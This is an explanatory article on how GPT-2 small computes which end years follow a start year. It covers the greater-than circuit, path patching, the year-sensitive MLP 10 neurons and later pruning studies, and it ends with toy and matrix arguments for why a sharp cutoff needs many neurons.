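# Year-specific MLP neurons in GPT-2's greater-than circuit: comparison or lookup?

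## What is the year-span task, and which parts of GPT-2 solve it?

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it continues with a two-digit number, and the number it ranks highest is greater than 32. It learned to do this without specific training, while learning to predict ordinary text. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced this ability to a circuit, a small part of the model's computational graph that suffices for the task.

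This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal computation. Researchers in the field still use the greater-than circuit as a test case, but how its last step works remains unresolved. The late layers of GPT-2 small make years after the start year more likely and other years less likely. They could do this by using the start year's numerical size, or by retrieving a separate answer learned for each start year during training.

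### Tokens, heads and MLP layers

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Its tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the example prompt ends on the century token "17" and the model has to predict the next token. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

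The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, between the input tokens and the logits. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The residual stream connects these components. It is a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding. Every head and MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector, which produces the logits, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs.

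An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP works at one position only. In GPT-2 small it consists of 3,072 neurons, each with an activation a that depends on the incoming vector x and a fixed output vector v. Apart from a constant, the layer's output is

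MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂(x)·v₃₀₇₂

The start year is several tokens before the end of the prompt, so an MLP at the last position can use it only after an attention head moves it there.

### The prompts and the two metrics

All prompts in the year-span task follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century token and YY, the start year, is the two-digit token after it. The model predicts the end year, which is valid if it is greater than YY. Hanna and colleagues used FrameNet, a lexical database, to collect 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as dynasty, siege, marriage and pilgrimage. They give the centuries as 11 to 17 and the start years as 02 to 98. That makes 7 × 97 = 679 distinct years (own calculation), the same number as in the version of the data that Hanna later published on Hugging Face as *greater than*.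 For their baseline measurement, however, they used a wider pool of 768 years between 1000 and 1899.

The gaps in the range come from the tokeniser. GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens. Multiples of 100 and the years of the 20th century are frequent enough to get single tokens, so in ordinary text 1700 is always "1700", never "17" followed by "00". A prompt ending in "17" with "00" as the answer would therefore require a token sequence that never occurred in GPT-2's training. Hanna and colleagues left out all such years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one valid and one invalid answer that GPT-2 could express as a two-digit token.

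Whether the task can be used in this form depends on the model's tokeniser. Llama 3 splits 1742 into "174" and "2", and Gemma 2 splits it into four digits, so Hanna's dataset card gives a different scoring formula for each. The two-digit form does work for some newer models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE rank a valid year first on 99.6% of prompts.

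Two metrics describe how well a model does. With p(y) for the probability of end year y, they are

probability difference = (sum of p(y) over all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) over all y ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both range from −1 to 1 and are usually reported as percentages. Probability difference measures whether the model favours valid years, but a model that answered 99 to every prompt would get a perfect score without using the start year. That model would not get a positive score on cutoff sharpness, which is positive only if the probabilities change at YY.

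On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small reached a probability difference of 81.7% (SD 19.3 points) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (SD 7.2 points). Since probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, invalid years received at most about 9% of the probability on average (own calculation). The model's most likely continuation was valid every time, as were 98.6% of its five most likely continuations.

A sharpness of 6% is about as large as one could expect, because GPT-2 spreads the valid probability over many years. Hanna and colleagues found that this probability stays high for 15 to 20 years after YY and then drops. If all of it were spread evenly over those years, each would get between 5% and 7% (own calculation). Hanna and colleagues suggest that the later drop reflects the training text, in which wars and pilgrimages have typical lengths. "Greater than" alone would not produce this drop, since 99 exceeds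 32 just as 33 does. GPT-2's output thus combines a sharp lower limit with a rough range of typical durations, and the circuit has to account for the limit.

### Patching a single path

A layer can contain start-year information without using it. Researchers can often train a separate classifier, called a probe, to extract a fact from a network's internal vectors even when the fact has no effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore relied on interventions, particularly path patching. This method treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that takes in its output. Because each node's input is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term for one receiver without changing that term for any other receiver.

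To measure the direct effect of MLP 10 on the logits when the prompt's start year is 1732, the experimenter also runs GPT-2 on the 01-input, which is the same prompt with the start year changed to 1701, and stores MLP 10's output at the last position. The experimenter then runs the 1732 prompt again, but sends the stored 1701 output to the logits, while the attention heads and MLP of layer 11 still receive MLP 10's original output from 1732. Any change in the prediction must come from the direct path. Older techniques replaced a component's output for all later components at once, so they could not separate its direct effect from its effect through layer 11.

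Using 01 makes errors easy to see, because a component that boosts years above 32 on the normal prompt will boost years above 01 on the 01-input, including the invalid years from 02 to 32. The patch thus replaces correct information with misleading information, which lowers the probability difference if the path matters. Patching the path from MLP 10 to the logits reduced performance by 56%. However, the heads that pick up the start year attend to it rather weakly when it is 01, so the greater-than behaviour is somewhat weaker on the 01-input than on other prompts.

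The same method works on longer paths. To learn what the layer 10 attention heads contribute through MLP 10, one patches two paths together: one from the heads through MLP 10 directly to the logits, and one that also passes through MLP 11 after MLP 10.

### From the start year to the end year

Hanna and colleagues built the circuit backwards from the logits. They first patched the direct path of each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, using a smaller set of 490 prompts to save computation. The components with the largest direct effects were MLPs 8 to 11, the last four in the model, and one attention head, a9.h1 (head 1 of layer 9). The team then tested what those MLPs depend on. MLP 11 relies mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and a9.h1. MLP 8 depends on six other heads, a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5 and a5.h1.

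That makes seven heads, but other descriptions often list eight. The conference poster by Hanna and colleagues adds a6.h1, as do the benchmark lists in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The text of the 2023 paper states explicitly that a6.h1 was not part of the original circuit and was added only for a different kind of prompt. Two figure captions in the same paper also name heads a7.h11 and a8.h10, probably by mistake for a7.h10 and a8.h11.

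The circuit has two stages. In the first, the seven heads attend from the last position to the start-year token. Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what the heads add to the residual stream at the last position. This method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, which GPT-2 uses to convert its final vector into logits, and shows which tokens the component raises or lowers. The attention heads' output has a spike at YY relative to the whole vocabulary, not only to other two-digit numbers. YY is never a valid end year, so the spike would be wrong as a prediction. Hanna and colleagues interpret it as a signal for later layers, with the heads copying the start year to the last position, where the MLPs can use it.

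The MLPs then turn that one number into a preference over end years. In the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above YY, for every YY. MLP 11 does much the same but favours roughly the first 50 years after YY, which looks like an upper limit on how long the event may last. MLP 8's output, however, shows only a diagonal tied to the start year, with no general rise for the years above it.

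One possible explanation was that MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs. Hanna and colleagues tested this by feeding the 01-input either to a layer's direct path to the logits or to its paths through the later MLPs.

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop, paths through later MLPs patched | Pattern in the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% | diagonal at the start year |
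| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% | years above YY |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% | years above YY |
| MLP 11 | no figure given | no later MLP exists | about 50 years after YY |

The percentages come from separate experiments and are not shares of a total, but they show a gradual shift from indirect to direct effects on the logits. MLP 8 acts mostly through later layers, MLP 9 acts almost equally through later layers and on the logits directly, and MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits directly. No single layer performs the whole operation, and the 2023 paper describes MLPs 9, 10 and 11 as computing it together. Hanna and colleagues separately studied how the thousands of neurons in MLP 10 produce that layer's pattern.

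A known flaw of the logit lens is that it skips GPT-2's rescaling of the residual stream just before the unembedding. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that includes the rescaling, patching direct paths and recording how the logits changed. The patterns were the same, and only their magnitudes differed.

At the position of the start-year token, the seven heads draw mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which in turn depend on the token's embedding. The complete route therefore runs from the embedding through the earliest layers, then through the seven heads to the last position, and then through MLPs 8 to 11 to the logits.

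### Tests of the circuit

To test whether the circuit omitted anything essential, Hanna and colleagues gave most of the model the 01-input and let the real start year through only along the circuit's paths. This is a demanding test because the circuit's MLPs still receive misleading input from every component outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original, and cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. The longer version of the circuit, which includes the early layers, still reached a probability difference of 71.5%.

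The reverse experiment tested whether the model can do the task without the circuit. The circuit's components received the 01-input, and everything else received the normal prompt. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. One would expect a negative figure if the circuit controls the cutoff, because a circuit given 01 favours the years soon after 01, and those are too early for most start years.

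*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits, including the greater-than circuit, for which it used the configuration from an earlier automated circuit-finding method. The greater-than circuit failed all three of the paper's ideal tests. It was not equivalent to the full model, which would require each to outscore the other on about half the prompts. Knocking out the circuit still left task-related information in the rest of the network. The circuit was also not minimal, since about half of its edges could be removed without making it match the model less closely. It did match the model more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's size, so the 2023 search had found something real.

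Shi and colleagues also found an odd result that is relevant to the −36.6% score. When they used 01-input replacements, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, but this did not happen when they set the outputs to zero instead. With 01-input replacements, one half of the model receives the 01-input and the other receives the true start year, a conflict that never occurs in normal use. The negative score is good evidence that the circuit matters, but its size depends partly on the choice of replacement.

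Other methods have found much the same components. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) automatically recovered a similar circuit, with several additional heads in layers 10 and 11. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced the strongest influences on MLP 10 back through head a9.h1 to early-layer units that respond to two-digit numbers.

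Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) re-examined the connections in the most detail, in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They calculated how much each component adds to the input of each later one in a single normal run, without patching. Layer 0 contributes heavily to everything, so they also ranked the components without it. In that ranking, every group of sources that Hanna and colleagues had named for a given receiver had at least one member in the top four. The match was weaker for individual heads. Of the six that feed MLP 8, a5.h5 came second but a8.h8 came 31st out of 60. Chen and colleagues stress that contribution is not the same as causal effect, so the low rank of a8.h8 does not refute its patching result. Their clearest confirmation is that MLP 8 was the largest single contributor to MLP 9, even with layer 0 included. The link from MLP 8 to MLP 11 ranked 27th without layer 0, which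 suggests that the last four MLPs pass on their results mainly from one layer to the next.

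## What does one neuron do when it receives the start year?

Hanna and colleagues studied MLP 10's neurons more closely because this layer acts mostly on the logits directly. The start year can change a neuron's activation but not its output vector.

### Activation times output pattern

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function called GELU to get its activation. GELU returns almost zero for clearly negative values and leaves clearly positive values almost unchanged. If only the start year in the prompt varies, the activation is a function of that year, a(YY). The values of a(YY) over all start years form the neuron's activation profile.

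Applying the logit lens to the output vector gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The numbers for the two-digit tokens are the neuron's output pattern, u(y), which is the amount by which one unit of activation raises or lowers the logit of end year y. Apart from the rescaling just before the unembedding, the neuron's contribution to that logit is

c(YY, y) = a(YY) × u(y)

Calculating this for every pair of start and end years gives an outer product, in which each entry of one list multiplies each entry of another. The 2023 paper shows the result as a heatmap with start years as rows and end years as columns. A cell is blue if the neuron raises that end year and red if it lowers it. The table below is a small heatmap for an invented neuron with the output pattern −0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 (own example).

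| Start year | Activation | End year 10 | End year 30 | End year 60 | End year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 80 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so in a real heatmap, the change in colour strength from row to row shows the activation profile, and the sequence of colours within a row shows the output pattern.

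### Why one neuron cannot produce the cutoff

For start year 50, the invented neuron correctly lowers 10 and 30 and raises 60 and 90. For start year 80, it still raises 60, which is now invalid, and a stronger activation makes this error larger.

No single neuron can compute greater-than for all start years. If one did, its contribution for start year 32 would have to jump between end years 32 and 33. The size of that jump is a(32) × [u(33) − u(32)], so u(33) and u(32) must differ. For start year 60, the jump would have to come between 60 and 61, so a(60) cannot be zero. But then a(60) × [u(33) − u(32)] is not zero either, so the neuron also separates 32 from 33 when the start year is 60, even though both are invalid end years. Hanna and colleagues explain that the activation scales a neuron's distribution over the logits without changing its shape, while the correct shape depends on the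 start year.

Negative activations do not solve this. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so a neuron can reverse its pattern only weakly. The reversed pattern also has its jumps in the same places.

One neuron can still raise the model's score, the probability difference, without helping to position the cutoff. If its output pattern rises steadily from 00 to 99, it makes late years more likely whatever the start year, and late years are valid for most start years. This matters for the experiment on MLP 10, which ranked neurons by probability difference.

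Two neurons added together can produce different cutoffs for different start years, which a single neuron cannot. Suppose the second neuron's activations for start years 20, 50 and 80 are 0, 0 and 2, and its output pattern is zero except for −0.3 at end year 60. The row for start year 50 does not change, but the row for 80 becomes −0.6, −0.3, −0.3, +0.9, so only 90 is still raised (own example). This gives two cutoffs, at least on this coarse grid, but GPT-2 has to place a cutoff at any of 97 start years, which takes many more distinct patterns.

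### Patching MLP 10 one neuron at a time

To find the neurons that matter, Hanna and colleagues took each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons in turn, patched its direct path to the logits with the 01-input, and recorded the change in probability difference. Before rescaling, patching a neuron this way changes the logit of end year y by [a(01) − a(YY)] × u(y).

Most neurons had almost no effect when patched. The 2023 paper ranks the rest by the size of their effect, shows heatmaps for the top ten, and describes three of those in words.

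| Rank in MLP 10 | Activation profile | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | near zero for start years from about 10 to 50, active for the others | a distinct pattern that varies by end year |
| 4th | roughly constant over start years | raises later years |
| 10th | active for about the last 10 start years | lowers all years |

The 4th neuron comes close to favouring late years on every prompt. It supports the model's general preference for later years but does little to mark where the valid years begin. According to Hanna and colleagues, many of the top neurons are similar, with contributions that hardly change with the start year.

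The 10th neuron responds to the start year but affects all end years alike. If a neuron lowers the logits of all two-digit years by the same amount, softmax moves probability to other tokens but leaves the ratio between any two years' probabilities unchanged, so the neuron cannot shift a cutoff. Hanna and colleagues point out that very few correct answers remain for these last start years, so the neuron may make two-digit years less likely when hardly any would fit.

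Only the 3rd neuron varies along both axes. Taken literally, the approximate limits make it active for start years 02 to 09 and 51 to 98, or 56 of the 97 (own calculation). Because it is inactive for the long stretch in between, its activation does not rise or fall steadily with the start year. It seems neither to measure how large the number is nor to detect one particular year.

### From ten neurons to two hundred

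Hanna and colleagues then added up the heatmaps of the ten most important neurons. None of the ten performs greater-than alone, but their sum roughly does, mostly raising years after the start year and lowering the others. The sum of the top 100 neurons came closer to the whole layer's pattern, and the sum of the top 200 came closer still. In these larger sums, the contribution always increases from YY to YY + 1, as a sharp cutoff requires.

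Ten neurons are 0.3% of the layer, 100 are 3.3% and 200 are 6.5% (own calculation). But the comparison is based on how the heatmaps look. The 2023 paper does not report probability difference or cutoff sharpness for a model in which only the top 10, 100 or 200 neurons of MLP 10 received the true start year, so we cannot tell how much of the layer's effect comes from each group.

Adding heatmaps raises a further problem because the logit lens skips a rescaling step. That step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall spread, which depends on all components together, so the effects of several neurons need not add up exactly. Hanna and colleagues therefore used path patching to measure the direct effects of the top three neurons, summed those of the top ten, and also patched all ten at once. The single-neuron heatmaps and the sum matched the logit lens in everything but magnitude.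 Patching the ten together gave the same result as summing their separate effects, so adding effects is sound for at least this many neurons.

The top three neurons are probably only weakly active when the start year is 01 (own inference), because their logit-lens and direct-effect heatmaps look alike. The logit lens shows a(YY) × u(y), while the direct effect depends on the difference between a(YY) and a(01). If a neuron were strongly active on the 01-input, the two heatmaps would differ by a copy of its output pattern in every row.

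In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to choose how many neurons to keep. They gave each head, MLP and neuron in GPT-2 an adjustable mask that mixed its normal activation with its activation on a prompt whose start year was 01. Training pushed as many masks as possible towards the 01 value while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. This left 382 neurons in MLP 8, 481 in MLP 9, 619 in MLP 10 and 420 in MLP 11, which is 1,902 of the 12,288 neurons in those four MLPs, or 15% (own calculation). The only other MLPs kept were those in layers 0 and 1.

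MLP 10 kept 619 neurons, the most of the four late layers. That is about a fifth of its total and three times as many as the largest group that Hanna and colleagues plotted. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 200 plotted neurons only had to produce a recognisable pattern, while the 619 had to work in a model where most other components had lost the true start year. Even so, both results contradict the idea that a few neurons in MLP 10 perform the greater-than computation.

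The pruned model scored 99.2% in accuracy, but the score excluded years within 10 of the start year. Haider and colleagues subtracted the probability of years more than 10 below the start year from the probability of years more than 10 above it, and counted a prompt as correct if the result was positive. They chose the 10-year window to stop a circuit from succeeding by always predicting a high number such as 99, but a model that did so would still get a perfect score for every start year up to 88 (own calculation). The training objective rewarded agreement with the full model's whole distribution, which offers some protection against this problem. Even so, a sharp step at YY could require more than 619 neurons.

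### How specific the neurons are to a year

"Year-specific" describes these neurons only loosely, partly because the information the attention heads pass on comes from the start year's two-digit token. The heatmaps have one row per two-digit start year, so 1132 and 1732 share a row. A neuron in MLP 10 could also respond to the century, since the prompt's last token is the century token, but the 2023 results do not separate the century's influence from that of the two-digit token. They show a response to a two-digit token in a sentence about years.

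The second reason is the neurons' activation profiles. A strictly year-specific neuron would be active for one start year and inactive for the other 96. Of the three neurons the paper describes, even the most selective is active for about 10 start years, and the least selective is active for nearly all of them.

This does not rule out narrower neurons further down the ranking, because ranking by average effect places them low. If a neuron were active only for start year 57, patching it might lower the probability difference by 50 points on those prompts. Averaged over equal numbers of prompts for all 97 start years, its effect would be about half a point (own calculation), making it hard to distinguish from the many neurons with almost no effect. The step between YY and YY + 1 that appears in the sums of 100 and 200 neurons could come from such narrow neurons, from the overlapping edges of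 broad ones, or from both. Later work on transcoder features gives more direct evidence on this question than the neuron heatmaps do.

Third, the neurons may have other functions. A neuron active for start years 89 to 98 might also be active for prices, page numbers or something unrelated to numbers. Hanna and colleagues measured activations only on their template sentences, not on ordinary text. They acknowledged this kind of gap, writing that data-driven methods would strengthen their study.

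Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, though not on the neurons themselves. They split each MLP's output weight matrix into two sparse matrices, creating new units that each combine the activations of some of the layer's neurons and write to some dimensions of the residual stream. They ranked all 9,208 units by estimated importance for the greater-than task, then examined what activates the top-ranked ones in 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2.

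The highest-ranked unit in layer 10 was most active on years, including 1758, 1775 and 1795, so it is not tied to one year. The second was most active on fragments of species names, so a unit can be important for the year-span task without its role being limited to numbers. The third was also most active on years. Of six leading units from layers 6, 8 and 10, four were related to numbers, quantities or measurements.

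However, the sample is very small, and most of the quoted passages concern lobsters. Such texts often place a species name beside the year in which someone first described it, as in "Homarus Weber, 1795", so the unit's apparent response to species names could partly reflect this one subject. A language model, GPT-5.5, proposed the labels from each unit's 20 strongest activations, so they may not describe what the units do at moderate activations.

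### What the 01-input can hide

The 01-input determines which neurons count as important. If a neuron is equally active for 01 and for YY, the patch replaces its activation with the same value, so it has no measured effect even if it adds a strong preference for late years to every prediction. The ranking therefore lists the neurons whose contribution changes when 01 replaces the start year, and may leave out some that the model needs.

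The 4th neuron must behave differently on the 01-input than on most other prompts, because it could not have ranked fourth if its activation were the same for every start year including 01 (own inference). The weak attention that Hanna and colleagues found for 01 may explain this, since less information about the start year then reaches the last position. A neuron that is active whenever a clear start year arrives, whichever year it is, would then have a nearly constant profile and still show a large effect under patching.

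The strength of this attention also varies across the other start years, but not in proportion to their size. When Hanna and colleagues patched only the signals that determine where the heads attend, performance fell by 15% relative to their circuit. Patching with 01 therefore changes both which start year the heads transmit and how strongly they transmit it.

Using 01 also gives more weight to late start years. If the true start year is 03, a patched component wrongly boosts only 02 and 03. If it is 90, the component wrongly boosts all 89 years from 02 to 90 (own calculation). The same fault in a neuron can therefore reduce performance much more when the start year is late, and neurons that matter mainly for early start years will tend to rank lower. This makes the 01-input better suited to finding a circuit than to comparing neurons that matter for different parts of the range.

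The experiment was also limited to direct paths to the logits, so neurons that work mainly through MLP 11 would go unnoticed. Hanna and colleagues studied only MLP 10 closely, though they observed that many neurons combine to produce the result in the other late MLPs too. MLP 8 in particular may contain neurons of a different kind, since its output is different.

Haider and colleagues' method also misses constant neurons, because it replaces a masked neuron's activation with its activation on the 01 prompt. Setting activations to zero would reveal these neurons, but it would put the model into a state that it never enters in normal use.

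### Removing neurons from the whole model

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, took this second route on a large scale. They permanently zeroed the weights of 30%, 50% or 70% of GPT-2's attention heads or MLP neurons, without retraining the model. They chose these components at random or by the size of their weights, which they call magnitude pruning. The neurons came from all 12 layers, so 30% means about 11,000 of 36,864 neurons (own calculation).

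Their score for the year-span task is the average logit of valid end years minus the average logit of invalid ones. The intact model scored 2.855. Degradation is the percentage of this score that a pruned model loses, so a value above 100% means that invalid years get a higher average logit than valid ones. The table gives the results at 30%, together with perplexity on simple stories, a general measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

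| Removed at 30% | Logit difference | Valid year ranked first | Degradation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.855 | 94.0% | none | 11.5 |
| neurons, by magnitude | −0.580 | 0.2% | 120.3% | 74.6 |
| neurons, at random | 0.421 | 33.8% | 85.3% | 102.1 |
| heads, by magnitude | 1.197 | 66.1% | 58.1% | 23.4 |
| heads, at random | 1.066 | 49.9% | 62.6% | 140.1 |

Removing neurons did the most damage under both selection methods. Models with half of their neurons removed never ranked a valid year first, while the model with half of its heads removed, selected by magnitude, still did so on 53.5% of prompts.

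Perplexity rose in every case, so part of the drop on the year-span task comes from the model getting worse at language in general. Removing random heads raised perplexity more than either kind of neuron removal, yet it harmed the year-span task less. General damage alone does not explain that difference, which supports the view that the task depends heavily on the MLPs. The comparison is uneven, since 30% of the neurons contain about twice as many weights as 30% of the heads (own calculation). It also provides no evidence about particular neurons in MLP 10, because the removed neurons were spread over the whole model, including the early layers that process the start-year token.

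The reason magnitude pruning was worse for neurons than random pruning is unclear. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it removes the most active neurons, which would be most likely to carry information about order, but this contradicts their description of the method, which says they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights. Another possible explanation is that random pruning took the same share from every layer, whereas magnitude pruning ranked all the model's neurons together and could therefore remove a much larger share from some layers than from others.

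Another of their measurements fits this account. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the intact model's internal vectors. Its relative error at layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 155.87 after magnitude pruning of neurons at 30%, but only to 0.69 after random pruning. The additional harm may therefore have begun near the input, long before the late MLPs (own inference).

This study lists different attention heads for the circuit than the 2023 paper does: a0.h1, a1.h5, a9.h1, a10.h7, a11.h0 and a11.h10. Only a9.h1 is among the seven heads that supply the late MLPs in the original. Head a0.h1 appears among the early layers in the original's longer version, and the other four do not appear there. The 2023 circuit has no heads in layers 10 and 11, and Haider and colleagues kept none there either. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) also counts six heads, including a0.h1 and a1.h5, but it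 calls a9.h1 the comparison head. Faumi and Sumanathilaka assign a9.h1 to "year difference" and the comparison to a10.h7, while the original account does not assign comparison to any head.

The discrepancy affects Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results on individual heads and the paths between them, but not their neuron results, which didn't require a list of heads. In their own estimate of direct contributions to the logits in the intact model, MLPs 9 and 10 contributed much more than any attention head, followed by MLP 8 and a9.h1, which were nearly equal.

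## How would a comparison differ from a table of years inside the network?

In a computer program, a comparison takes two numbers and returns true or false. The year-span task gives GPT-2 only one of them. The prompt contains the start year, but the end year is what the model has to predict, so the late MLPs must turn a single start year into a score for every possible end year. For start year x and end year y, that score is approximately

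M(x, y) = Σ aⱼ(x)·uⱼ(y)

where the sum runs over the neurons j, aⱼ is a neuron's activation profile and uⱼ is its output pattern. M is a table with a row for each start year and a column for each end year. In a correct table, each row is low up to the start year and high after it.

Any mechanism of this form stores part of the answer. Training fixes the output patterns, and they must contain some information about which end years come later than others. The competing explanations differ mainly in what makes the neurons active:

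- A comparison mechanism represents the size of the start year and derives the cutoff from it.
- A per-year lookup stores a separate answer for each start year and makes no use of their order. It would work equally well if the start years were names.
- A range rule is a unit that is active for a run of neighbouring start years and raises the end years that follow them.

### Three designs for five years

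A toy version with years 1 to 5 (own example) shows how different neurons can produce the same table. Start year 5 has no valid end year, so the table needs rows only for start years 1 to 4. Each design below uses four neurons. In the threshold design, the layer's constant adds 1 to every end year's score, and the neurons subtract 1 from the scores of invalid end years.

| Neuron | Per-year lookup | Thresholds | Range rules |
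|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start 1: raises 2, 3, 4, 5 | start 1 or later: lowers 1 | start 1 or 2: raises 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | start 2: raises 3, 4, 5 | start 2 or later: lowers 2 | start 3 or 4: raises 5 |
| 3 | start 3: raises 4, 5 | start 3 or later: lowers 3 | start 1: raises 2 |
| 4 | start 4: raises 5 | start 4: lowers 4 | start 3: raises 4 |

For start year 3, the per-year lookup uses only neuron 3, which raises end years 4 and 5. In the threshold design, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active and cancel the +1 at end years 1, 2 and 3. With the range rules, neuron 2 raises end year 5 and neuron 4 raises end year 4. All three designs leave end years 4 and 5 at +1 and the others at 0, and they also agree for the other start years.

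The threshold design is a comparison mechanism if its neurons compute their activations from the size of the start year. Neuron 3, for example, could receive a quantity that grows with the start year and become active once that quantity passes a fixed level. But the same neuron could have one learned weight for the token 3 and another for the token 4, without using size. Its activation profile would be the same in both cases, so a profile alone cannot show that a neuron uses size.

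Profiles can still rule out some ways of representing the start year. If the start years lay in order on a straight line in the residual stream, with no other differences between them, each neuron's weighted sum of inputs would rise or fall steadily with the year. GELU would then make each neuron active either from some year onwards or up to some year, as in the threshold design. Neurons for single years, or for runs in the middle of the range, need an arrangement with more dimensions, such as a curve. The third-ranked neuron of MLP 10 is inactive from about 10 to 50 and active on either side, so the years in the layer's input must differ along more than a single straight line (own inference).

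### Errors after deleting a neuron

Deleting a neuron affects each design differently. The next table shows which end years are still raised after deleting neuron 2 from the per-year lookup, neuron 2 from the threshold design, or neuron 1 from the range rules (own example).

| Start year | Correct end years | Per-year lookup | Thresholds | Range rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
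| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | none | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2, 5 | 5 |

The per-year lookup loses the whole row for start year 2, so it gives no answer for that year but still gives correct answers for the neighbouring start years. The threshold design has an error in one column, because end year 2 stays raised for every start year from 2 onwards. For start year 2, this looks like a cutoff one year too early, but for start year 4 it leaves a single invalid end year far below the cutoff.

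In the range rules, the deletion removes a rectangular block covering two start years and three end years. Deleting their neuron 3 instead would remove only end year 2 for start year 1, right at the cutoff. A system of range rules therefore contains some neurons that set the broad pattern and others that correct its edge.

The number of errors would not distinguish all these cases, because the deletions from the per-year lookup and the threshold design each produce three wrong entries. An experiment has to record the start year and end year of each error. Hanna and colleagues instead ranked MLP 10's neurons by their average effect on the probability difference.

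### Why a sharp cutoff takes many neurons

With 100 years instead of five, the ideal table has 99 rows for start years 00 to 98 and 99 columns for end years 01 to 99. An entry is 1 if the end year is greater than the start year and 0 otherwise, so the 4,950 ones form a triangle. Each neuron adds one product of an activation profile and an output pattern, so the number of neurons limits how closely their sum can match the triangle.

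The singular value decomposition gives that limit. It splits any table into products of one row profile and one column pattern, ordered by size. No other sum of K products comes closer to the table in squared error than its first K terms. For an n × n triangle of ones, the size of term k, called its singular value, is

σₖ = 1 / (2 sin((2k − 1)π / (4n + 2)))

*Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2022), a paper on releasing running totals without exposing individual data, proves this formula with an argument it credits to Gilbert Strang. Multiplying by the triangle adds up a series, so multiplying by its inverse subtracts neighbouring entries. The inverse times its own transpose is a matrix with 2s along the diagonal, except for a 1 at one end, and −1s beside the diagonal. The eigenvectors of this matrix are waves. Subtracting neighbouring entries shrinks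 the slowest wave the most, so adding up the series amplifies it the most, and it dominates the triangle.

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared entries, which is 4,950 for n = 99. The first term accounts for 81% of this sum, the first three for 93% and the first ten for 98% (own calculation). *Bounds on the spectrum of nonsingular triangular (0,1)-matrices* (Kaarnioja, 2020) gives 4n²/π² as the leading term of the largest squared singular value. The full sum is about n²/2, so the first term's share approaches 8/π², or 81%, as the number of years n grows (own calculation).

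A neuron that followed this first term would be most active for the earliest start years and would raise the latest end years most. For start year 50, it would raise end year 25 by 0.34, 50 by 0.63, 51 by 0.64 and 99 by 0.89 (own calculation). This pattern is broadly right, since late years are more often valid, but it raises 50 almost as much as 51, even though only 51 is a valid end year.

Adding terms enlarges the step slowly. In the ideal table, every row jumps by 1 between the start year and the next year. With only the first K terms, the average jump is exactly K/99. This is because multiplying the K-term table by the inverse of the full one turns its entries into differences between neighbouring end years, and the differences at the cutoff add up to K (own calculation). Ten terms capture 98% of the squared total but only 10% of the jump. In the middle of the range, they spread most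 of the rise over about ten years.

The table below compares this limit with two of the designs from the five-year example (own calculation). In the range-rule design, the first neuron raises end years 50 to 99 when the start year is between 00 and 49. The next two neurons divide each half in the same way, and so on. The per-year lookup covers the earliest start years first because they have the most valid end years.

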